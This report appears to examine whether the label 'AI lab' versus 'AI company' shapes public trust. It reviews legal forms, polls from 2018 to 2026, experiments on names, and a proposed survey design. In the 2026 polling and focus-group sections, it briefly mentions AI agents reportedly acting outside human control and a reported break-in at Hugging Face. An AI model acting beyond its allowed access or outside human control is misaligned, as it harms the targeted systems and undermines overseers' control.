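| Mistral AI | French simplified joint-stock company | Depends on its articles | None known | Private |
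| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company | Liang, as majority owner | None known | Private |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | Its board | Yes | No shares |

The three organisations of the eleven with "lab" or "research" in their names have different legal forms: one is a division of a listed advertising business, one is a private Chinese company, and one, Thinking Machines Lab, is an American public benefit corporation. Of these three, only Thinking Machines Lab has a special duty to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2 also have such a duty, but neither word is in their names.

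One founder can overrule everyone else at Meta, DeepSeek and, if the reports are right, Thinking Machines Lab. Readers who associate "lab" with academia might expect nearly the opposite. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Musk has at least as much control over xAI, whose name contains neither word. Founders who want to keep control may be common in technology, whatever they call their companies.

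A parent company's name is a better guide to who controls an AI unit. Google, Meta and Microsoft each begin their AI unit's name with their own, and each company's chief executive decides who runs the unit.

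## Whom does the public trust to build AI?

People in many countries trust universities more than technology companies to develop AI. In the United States, about a quarter of adults trust the leaders of AI companies, and in March 2026 fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. But Americans also rate AI scientists well below scientists in general, so AI researchers do not automatically share the good reputation of science.

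### The American public in 2018

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) compared public confidence in many kinds of organisation. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the study between 6 and 14 June 2018, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Respondents rated their confidence in each of five names, picked at random from a list of 15, to develop AI. They also rated five names from a slightly different list on managing AI in the public's best interests.

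Half of respondents had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies. Confidence in nonprofits, with OpenAI as the example, was slightly lower than for researchers and the military and similar to that for technology companies, so being a nonprofit did not put OpenAI clearly ahead of businesses.

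The universities' six-point lead over technology companies was also small, only just larger than chance could produce. Each person rated only a third of the list, so about 667 people rated each name, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

Facebook's reputation affected trust in it more than its category did. Respondents rated it lowest of any organisation, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it at all. Two months before the survey, Mark Zuckerberg had testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The scandal cannot fully explain the low rating, because a pilot survey in July 2017 had already found much less confidence in Facebook than in other organisations.

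Of the respondents, 41% had confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI and 26% had confidence in the federal government. When Zhang and Dafoe named a large technology company, respondents trusted it less than they trusted "tech companies" in general. Few people knew OpenAI at the time, so the questionnaire briefly described it, and many respondents must have been judging the description.

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund paid for the research together with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Zhang and Dafoe thank Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who both worked at OpenAI, for comments. Zhang and Dafoe had registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which left little room for anyone to influence the results.

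### AI researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists a similar question. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Respondents imagined that each organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, then rated how much they would trust it to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

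The researchers gave scores above 2 only to scientific associations and to intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. Among companies, they trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most, and they trusted Facebook least of the American ones.

OpenAI announced its "capped-profit" subsidiary in March 2019, between the two surveys. Comparing the surveys cannot show how the change affected trust in OpenAI, because almost everything else differed too. The first survey covered ordinary Americans and the second covered specialists from many countries, and these groups disagreed sharply even about organisations whose form had stayed the same. Researchers gave the United Nations an average of 1.74, while the public gave it 1.06. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. A difference in their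 ratings of OpenAI could easily have come from the difference in who was surveyed.

The questions also differed, with the public rating OpenAI on developing AI and the researchers imagining it with power over advanced AI. Many researchers also knew OpenAI from its papers and staff, and had seen it withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, a decision that divided the field. Measuring the effect of the new structure would have required asking similar people the same question before and after March 2019. It would also have required ratings of an organisation that had not changed, to allow for any general shift in opinion about AI.

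In the 2019 results, DeepMind and OpenAI were both among the companies that researchers trusted most, although DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary of Google's parent company and OpenAI was partly a nonprofit. This suggests that legal form did not determine trust among people who knew the organisations well.

### Universities and companies since 2024

A more recent survey found a wider gap between universities and companies. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Respondents rated how confident they were in each of five kinds of organisation to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table shows the share with high or very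 high confidence, as reported in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Kind of organisation | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 47% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 55% |
| Government | 26% | 39% |
| Other commercial organisations | 23% | 39% |

In advanced economies, universities were 20 points ahead of big technology companies, but in emerging economies the gap was only three points. In China, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, more than 90% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies.

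KPMG's examples of big technology companies are Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent. OpenAI had been an example of a nonprofit six years earlier, in 2018. Because KPMG grouped these companies together, someone who trusted OpenAI but distrusted Meta had to give a single answer for both. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells advice on using and checking AI systems.

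Americans prefer academics as a source of advice on AI safety too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, commissioned the polling firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% included international bodies or AI researchers at universities or nonprofits among the sources they would trust most. Far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders.

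That 69% combines three answers, so it doesn't measure trust in academics alone. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) ranks university researchers as the most trusted, followed by international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Trusting someone's advice on safety is also different from wanting them to build AI. A person might consult a professor about a new drug's dangers and still expect a drug company to make it.

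On a separate question about who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then the companies developing the technology.

The answers varied with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about the abilities of current AI systems, and the 15% who scored low trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and nonprofits. This group most often wanted the technology companies to decide on development. People who used AI often, worked in technology or called themselves experts were also more open to company involvement, so support for companies does not simply fall as familiarity with AI rises.

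The Future of Life Institute has an interest in results that favour regulation. The survey described both the great benefits that supporters of advanced AI expected and the serious risks that critics warned of. It also asked respondents to consider human extinction and mass unemployment as reasons not to develop advanced AI. If those questions came before the ones about trust, they may have made companies look worse.

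### Which companies people have heard of

Many Americans have no opinion of Anthropic or xAI because they have not heard of them. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) ran with YouGov from 13 to 20 March 2026. The 2,187 registered voters surveyed ticked the companies they had heard of from a list of ten real companies and a fictional one, Moros.

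At least 92% of respondents had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. The figure was 74% for OpenAI, 54% for Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for DeepSeek and 15% for xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, which means few people were ticking names at random.

Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less, 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and about 12 points higher among men than women. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 29 points more likely than those over 65 to have heard of DeepSeek. Firm opinions in a poll on trust in Anthropic will therefore come disproportionately from educated Democrats, whose politics may affect the result as much as anything the company has done.

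Some of the voters who did not recognise xAI may have used its chatbot, Grok, or seen it on X. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask about products, or about why people knew a company. Awareness of Anthropic has probably risen since March, because its share sale that autumn was front-page news. But people who recognise a company's name may not know its legal form, and someone who has never heard of Anthropic cannot be reassured by its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

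### AI companies in the polls of 2026

Most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies in a poll released on 30 September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of adults had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The university conducted the poll with its schools of business and of computing.

Respondents also favoured, by 86% to 9%, making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The poll followed widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside human control and came a month after METR published its report on the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the distrust may be a reaction to that news, though opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life had barely changed since Quinnipiac's poll in March.

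The Future of Life Institute cites a lower figure from the Pew Research Center, which reported in April 2025 that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew's 59% and Quinnipiac's 74% do not show a trend, because Pew asked about companies' conduct and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders, whom people may judge differently.

Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups on their messages, also found in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that people dislike AI companies and their leaders. Respondents thought the industry had too much influence over lawmakers. Many still used AI regularly, including for questions about their health and household budgets, so high use is poor evidence that people trust the developers.

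British opinion is similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that about three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

Despite distrust of AI companies, more US adults support industry funding for research involving AI than federal funding. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. In the survey, 61% supported research involving AI, 52% supported industry funding for it and 46.5% supported federal funding. Fewer opposed industry funding (24%) than federal funding (32%).

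The questions were about who should pay for research, so the answers don't necessarily show whether people think company money taints it. People who think so might be expected to prefer public funding, but a taxpayer might want companies to bear the cost without believing their results. The university paid for the survey with money from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research.

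### AI scientists and other scientists

Those who think the word "lab" flatters AI companies assume that an association with science increases trust. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how far that holds for AI. It uses surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which drew respondents from a nationally representative panel of US adults. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate science. In February 2024, another 1,555 answered questions about AI science and science in general, and 1,716 did so a year later.

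Respondents rated each field from 1 to 5 on 13 items, grouped under credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, self-correction and benefit. The table gives average scores for seven of the items. Higher scores are more favourable on every item.

| Item | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
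| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefiting the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Having mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scored below science in general on all 13 items in 2025. Walter and colleagues attribute its poor overall rating mainly to doubts about its prudence, specifically the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest score on that item in both years. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% of respondents agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences.

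Prudence explains the gap between AI scientists and climate scientists better than the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists were furthest behind climate scientists on unintended consequences, by 0.66 points, and almost as far behind on trustworthiness, by 0.65. But scientists in general also do badly on unintended consequences, and AI scientists were only 0.52 points behind them. The gap was wider on trustworthiness (0.59) and personal benefit (0.54). On cutting corners, which also seems to be a matter of prudence, the gap was only 0.11.

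AI scientists scored highest on competence. Americans appear to believe that these scientists know what they are doing, but to doubt whether they are careful, honest or on the public's side. Winning a Nobel Prize or proving a famous theorem gives people more reason to believe in a company's ability, which they already doubted least.

The overall rating of AI scientists did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, although many more people were using chatbots by then. Walter and colleagues conclude that the negative view is more than a passing panic about a new technology.

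Political differences also suggest that people judge AI separately from the rest of science. In 2025 liberals rated science in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, and the gap for climate science was 1.32 points in 2023. The gap for AI was 0.28 points. If people who admire science held AI in the same regard, the gap for AI should have been much larger. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

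The Wisconsin survey does suggest a weaker connection, between respect for science and support for AI research. Eom and colleagues divided respondents by how much authority they grant to science as an institution. Of those who grant it the most, 75% supported AI research and 64.5% supported industry funding for it, compared with 50% and 42% of those who grant it the least. But the two groups were about equally worried, with 48% of the first and 53% of the second considering AI mostly or very risky for society.

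These findings are evidence against the idea that an association with science brings trust in AI, since AI scientists should then score about as well as other scientists. The association could still have a smaller benefit. Americans may trust an "AI scientist" less than other scientists but more than an "AI executive", and Walter and colleagues did not ask people to rate AI companies or their executives on the same scale. Some respondents may also have pictured company employees when they read about AI scientists, since companies build most of the best-known models. If so, the score already includes some distrust of business.

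### Brand, category and wording

Survey results depend heavily on the answers people can choose from. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys on AI itself. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Gallup, which also offered a middle answer, found that only 9% had a positive view. All five surveys found more negative than positive opinions, so the direction is reliable even though the percentages are not comparable.

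The same problem affects questions about developers. In KPMG's figures for advanced economies, 30% of people had high confidence in big technology companies and another 34% had moderate confidence. A journalist could accurately report that either 30% or 64% trust these companies. Quinnipiac offered no such middle option, so its respondents had to choose between "some" trust and "not so much".

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Zhang and Dafoe carried out the 2018 survey. The researchers found low to middling trust in technology companies, based mostly on American and British evidence. They also warn that the wording and order of questions, and who is asked, can change the results. Few high-quality surveys repeat the same questions over many years, so it is hard to tell whether trust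 in AI developers has fallen since 2018 or pollsters have started asking harsher questions.

Even a perfectly worded poll would leave it unclear why people trust a company, because each answer is a single number that combines many impressions. If a poll found that people trust OpenAI more than Meta, they might like ChatGPT, remember Cambridge Analytica, vaguely believe that OpenAI is a charity, or think better of a company that does not run a social network.

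The pollsters called developers "tech companies", "big technology companies" or "AI companies", so their results cannot show whether people would trust "AI labs" more. Testing that would require a survey experiment.

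## Does an organisation's name or legal label change how far people trust it?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust a developer more when it is called an "AI lab" than when it is called an "AI company". Experiments on related questions suggest that people rate research less favourably when they know a company is involved, and that adding a university offsets only a little of this effect. If the word "lab" raises trust at all, it may do so mainly by making it less obvious that the developer is a business.

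### Experiments on AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how wording affects opinion, ran survey experiments with 7,867 US adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023 for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Each person either read one short message about AI before answering questions or went straight to the questions. The messages differed in their metaphors, their explanations of bias and their appeals to values such as fairness. They referred to "companies", "corporations" and "developers", but the researchers did not compare the effects of these words, though they could easily have done so.

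One pair of messages came fairly close to testing the effect of a name. In one version "the wealthy and powerful" had rigged the system, and in the other big corporations had, but the versions also differed in whole sentences. The questionnaire also included statements such as "I am confident that corporations can reduce bias in AI". Replacing "corporations" with "AI labs" for a random half of the respondents would have tested the effect of the name.

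Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026 that tested messages about AI risk. In Engagious' outline of the message, "AI labs" report incidents and "companies" keep a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, but it does not compare the two terms. A real event seems to have mattered more than word choice. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second described the break-in at Hugging Face instead, and participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as implausible. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled comparison.

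*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) tested which traits of an AI company raise trust. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore, recruited through Telegram groups, each rated 40 short descriptions of companies. The descriptions varied five traits, each with three levels, giving 243 possible companies. The first 13 ratings were practice, leaving 27 per person and 16,200 in all.

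Openness mattered most. In the researchers' model, a company with the worst level of every trait scored about 2.9. Fully explaining how its technology works added 1.82 points, and explaining it selectively added 0.87. Foreseeing benefits for society and listening to customers added 1.52 points compared with doing neither. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.62 points, and having technology that could handle a variety of complex environments added only 0.14.

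Participants valued these explanations even though nothing suggested they could understand them. Prissé and colleagues suspect that participants expected other people to evaluate the technology and planned to listen to them. Academic science earns trust in much the same way. Few people read the papers, but publication lets experts object. A name that leads readers to expect such openness could therefore raise trust. If "lab" led one more reader in ten to assume full explanations instead of none, the average rating would rise by about 0.18 points.

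Every description in the experiment called the organisation "the company", so the results cannot show whether "lab" has this effect. They may also exaggerate how much the traits matter in ordinary life, because someone who reads 40 nearly identical descriptions in a row will notice whatever changes. A newspaper reader sees one description and may not believe it. The participants were 32 years old on average and probably included a higher proportion of students than the general population.

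Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, compared trust in AI advances with trust in other scientific advances. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned 1,491 US adults from a nationally representative panel to read three short passages about either advances in AI or advances without AI. Both sets covered language, medicine and dating. After each passage, people rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted the advance.

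Participants trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) In medicine, differences in excitement, fear, understanding and expected benefit to humanity statistically accounted for about 90% of the gap.

But the passages described different things, so the gap is not the effect of the label "AI". In the dating pair, one passage was about romantic relationships with chatbots such as Replika, and the other was about hormones and brain pathways in people in love. A reader can accept a finding about the brain and still dislike the idea of a chatbot companion. A cleaner experiment would describe the same cancer test to everyone and tell only half of them that it used AI.

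The result still matters for the phrase "AI lab", because its two words may affect trust in opposite ways. "Lab" may remind people of science, which Americans generally respect, while "AI" reminds them of something they trust less. An experiment on the word "laboratory" in chemistry or medicine would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of "lab" in "AI lab".

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that calling someone a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference to how people rated AI's effect on the environment. They surveyed 2,142 US adults in 2025 and randomly assigned most of them to read a text from either a scientist or a journalist about either the benefits or the harms of AI for the environment. A control group read nothing. Respondents then rated AI's effect from −100 to 100.

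The good news raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The bad news lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Who was speaking evidently made hardly any difference to these readers, who responded to what the text said. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on science. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about AI's effects, and someone might believe a scientist and a journalist equally about electricity use but trust one more than the other to run an AI company.

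### Who employs the scientists?

Experiments that vary where scientists work are further from AI, but they better match the difference between a laboratory and a business. In *Public opinion and trust in scientists* (2008), Christine Critchley asked Australians about stem cell researchers, described as working in either a public university or a private company. People trusted the university researchers more, largely because they thought those researchers were less self-interested and more likely to benefit the public.

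Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, examined partnerships between companies and universities. They described a planned study of trans fats in food to 526 US adults, recruited through Amazon's online job site Mechanical Turk. The study's partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly they expected the partners to behave, for example whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings. A second experiment, with 627 people, used a study of genetically modified grain and replaced the CDC with the Food and Drug Administration.

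| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |

Only 30 to 42 people rated each of these partnerships, so the averages over all 15 combinations are more reliable. Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including Purdue raised it by 0.21 and 0.18. Neither gain was statistically significant alone, but their similarity suggests that Purdue did help a little, perhaps a quarter as much as Kellogg's hurt. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised the rating more, by 0.41 and 0.27 points, so an independent critic may reassure people more than a prestigious partner does.

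Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's and the other three organisations because students in a pre-test viewed them more favourably than similar ones. In a third study, 222 people gave their opinion of the trans fats partnership in their own words. When it included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% when it did not. One person was reminded of "the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

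A real university adds only about 0.2 points to a partnership, so the word "lab", which vaguely suggests a university, will probably add less. But everyone in these experiments could see the company's name, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the partners. "AI lab" might work differently, by leading readers to overlook that the organisation is a company. In the trans fats experiment, Purdue alone scored 1.53 points higher than Kellogg's alone, so a reader who mistook a company for a university might misjudge it by about that much.

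Safeguards did little to offset the effect of a commercial partner in two later experiments. Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of interest mitigation procedures may have little influence*, again described a partnership to study trans fats. In the first experiment, with 1,263 people, the partnership also had one of three safeguards: rules to keep the university's researchers free from the other partners' influence, an independent advisory board, or a promise to publish all data and analyses. The industry partner again lowered perceived fairness substantially, and any one safeguard appeared to help relatively little. In the second experiment, with 1,076 people, combining safeguards had little benefit.

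The small effect of a promise to publish data seems to conflict with the large effect of openness in Singapore, but the study designs may explain part of the difference. Besley and colleagues gave each person one partnership to judge, while the Singapore participants compared dozens of companies and could see which ones explained themselves. The Singapore experiment also included no universities or charities, so openness may raise trust in a company relative to other companies without making people trust it as they would a university. If an independent advisory board did so little for a food company's research, telling people about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might not reassure them much either.

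Interviews about medical AI suggest how people reason about developers, but they cannot measure the effect of a label. Almost all the patients interviewed for *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* about an AI tool for use during childbirth associated universities with public benefit and companies with profit. Obstetricians and midwives interviewed for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* mostly did not care who had developed such a tool, as long as it worked.

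Even experts may care who developed an AI system. In *From resistance to reliance*, 16 of 18 radiologists said the institution behind a system influenced their trust, and they preferred universities and non-commercial groups. Two added that a good name might persuade them to try a system, but that accuracy would decide whether they adopted it. Focus groups in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* were suspicious of private organisations, but some participants expected them to develop technology much faster than the public sector, which suggests that people can trust a company's ability more than its motives.

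### Nonprofits, benefit corporations and dotcoms

In *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (2010), Jennifer Aaker, Kathleen Vohs and Cassie Mogilner likewise found in three experiments that consumers judged nonprofits to be warmer but less competent than businesses, and were less willing to buy from nonprofits. A web address ending in ".org" instead of ".com" could be enough of a cue. When the researchers added signs of credibility that made the nonprofit seem more competent, people became as willing to buy from it as from the business.

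OpenAI's early description of itself as a nonprofit may therefore have made it seem better-intentioned but less competent. "Lab" could have a different effect, because it suggests technical skill as well as distance from commerce. But the experiments were about shopping, where sellers lose customers if they seem incompetent. When people fear that a technology may be too powerful, a developer that seems competent but not well-intentioned could worry them more.

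The effect of "public benefit corporation" on trust is harder to predict. A lawyer will know what the term requires of directors, while someone who has never seen it may notice only "public benefit" and think of a charity. People can also easily confuse it with "Certified B Corporation", a certificate that the nonprofit B Lab awards to businesses that meet its social and environmental standards. An experiment with the B Lab logo tests the certificate's reputation and provides little evidence about the legal form.

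A proper test of the legal label would compare three versions of the same description. The first would call the developer "a company", the second would call it "a public benefit corporation", and the third would use the second label and add a sentence explaining the directors' duty. If the label raised trust only when unexplained, people would be responding to its pleasant wording rather than to the law. If it raised trust only when explained, people would value the legal form but not understand it from the label alone.

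The best-known evidence that a name alone can be valuable comes from the stock market. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74% more than the market's movements would explain. The gain was similar whether a company did much of its business online or hardly any.

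Cooper, Rau and colleagues reported in 2005 that companies gained value by dropping internet-related names after the dotcom crash. The benefit of such a name evidently depended on how investors felt about the internet at the time. By analogy, "lab" may help a company while people admire AI research and harm it after a serious accident.

Share prices do not measure public trust, though. An investor who knew a new name changed nothing could still buy the stock, expecting others to pay more for it later. A member of the public who reads "AI lab" has no such reason to go along with other people's enthusiasm.

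### Alameda Research

Sam Bankman-Fried was unusually frank about choosing a company name for its effect. He founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, and it collapsed in 2022 along with FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. Before the collapse, he told an interviewer that he had kept cryptocurrency out of the firm's name because banks were wary of cryptocurrency businesses, while everyone was happy to serve a research institute.

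The remark illustrates how a name can hide a business. Bankman-Fried wanted the word "research" to keep bank staff from thinking of cryptocurrency; he did not claim it would make people admire Alameda's discoveries. But this is only one founder's description of what he expected. It does not show that any bank opened an account because of the name, and it is not evidence about AI developers' motives. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for taking FTX customers' money, much of it through Alameda, but he could have committed the same crime whatever the company was called.

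### Four ways a name might work

Critics of "lab" usually have borrowed credibility in mind, where a reader who respects universities transfers some of that respect to a company whose name sounds academic. If this happens, the word should most affect people who think highly of science. Critchley found that people trusted university scientists more, which is consistent with this idea, but the small benefit of adding Purdue suggests that little of the respect carries over to a partner they know is a company.

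Founders who call their organisation a lab may be signalling to recruits and the public that research comes first. Economists usually expect a signal to be informative only if it is harder for an insincere sender to give than for a sincere one. By that standard, "nonprofit" is a fairly good signal, because founders who legally use it give up the right to distribute profits. Founders give up nothing by using "lab", so a careful reader should learn little from it. In the Singapore experiment, concern for society added an extra 0.4 points when the company also explained its technology fully. Prissé and colleagues conclude that people trust a company's statements more when its actions support them.

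Many readers may ignore the label. They might skim over "lab" as they skim over "Inc.", or take it to mean a company like OpenAI. The experiment with scientists and journalists gives this explanation some support. If it is right, experiments that exclude inattentive participants would overestimate the effect of names in everyday life.

The last possibility is that the name causes a backlash. People who expect a laboratory to behave like a university may judge it more harshly than an ordinary company when it hides an unwelcome result or lobbies against a law. The name would then help the company at first and harm it later. None of the experiments described here tested this, because none gave an organisation a flattering name and then revealed conduct that contradicted it. The Hugging Face story alarmed focus groups, but no comparison group heard the same story about an "AI company" instead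 of an "AI lab".

### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would change only one word. Half the respondents would read about "an AI lab that makes a chatbot and sells it to businesses", and the other half about "an AI company" that does the same. In each half, some would read about a developer they know, such as OpenAI, and others about an invented one. People already have opinions about OpenAI, so the label should affect their trust in it less than their trust in an invented developer, about which they have little other information.

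Respondents would then answer separate questions about competence, motives and regulation, such as whether they expect the developer to build reliable AI, whether they think it would put the public's safety before profit, and whether the government should test its models before release. The question about regulation matters most for policy, because a name could make people like a developer better without making them want it less closely supervised. To avoid drawing attention to the label too early, the survey would wait until the end to ask how much research respondents think the developer does and whether they took it for a company, a charity or part of a university.

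After giving their first answers, everyone would read that the developer had withheld research that made its product look bad, and would then rate the developer again. The four mechanisms would produce different results.

| Mechanism | "Lab" compared with "company" at first | After the bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credibility | Better on competence and motives, especially among people who respect science | Some of the advantage remains |
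| Signal of intent | Better on motives, with little change in competence | Advantage disappears as conduct replaces the signal |
| Ignored label | No difference | No difference |
| Backlash | Could be better or the same | "Lab" scores below "company" |

The experiment would have to be large, because one word is unlikely to change many minds. Suppose 40% of people trust the motives of an "AI company" and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45% for an "AI lab". They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, the usual standard for statistical significance. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then

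n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.40)² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the final term is the square of the difference to be detected. The two groups together need about 3,060 people.

Because the difference is squared, small effects take far more people to detect than large ones. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 people per group, but a rise to 42% would take almost 9,500. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, so it could find no effect even if the word "lab" changed the minds of one person in twenty.

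If each of the three main questions carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, assuming the answers are unrelated. Dividing the 5% among the questions keeps the overall risk to no more than 5%, but raises the number of people needed in each group to about 2,040. The researchers could instead choose one question in advance as the main test. The question about motives would be the natural choice, because critics of the word "lab" expect it to mislead people about motives.

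It is even harder to find out whether the word "lab" matters more for unknown developers than for well-known ones. If it raised trust by five points for the invented developer and not at all for OpenAI, confirming the difference would take about 3,040 people in each of four groups, or about 12,000 in all. It would be cheaper to test the invented developer first and add OpenAI only if the word had an effect.

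The main analysis should include everyone, even people who cannot remember which word they saw. Besley and colleagues reasonably excluded such people because they wanted to know how an industry partner affects those who notice it. But the complaint about "lab" is that it influences the public, which includes people who barely pay attention.

Even this experiment would measure only the effect of reading the term once, whereas people who follow the news have seen "AI lab" hundreds of times. Repetition could strengthen the association with science or weaken it until the phrase means little more than "OpenAI and its rivals". A news website could test this by randomly assigning regular readers to see one term or the other for several months, then surveying them.

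## What should laws, journalists and researchers call these organisations?

For most readers, "AI company" is the most accurate short name for OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI, because it makes clear that the organisation is a business. But a law needs a term with a definition that a court can apply, and a researcher who compares Anthropic with a nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI needs a term that covers both.

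### What each term covers

| Term | Includes | Leaves out | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Usually organisations that train leading models, sometimes a single team | Varies with the writer; Google is sometimes in and sometimes out | Science, and perhaps distance from commerce |
| AI company | Any business that makes or sells AI | Nonprofits and university groups | Commerce |
| Frontier AI company | Businesses with the most capable models | Nonprofits, and businesses some way behind the leaders | Commerce and technical leadership |
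| AI developer | Anyone who builds AI | Organisations that only use it | Very little about ownership or motive |
| Frontier developer, in state law | Anyone who has trained a model above a set amount of computing | Makers of smaller models, however capable | Nothing beyond the definition |
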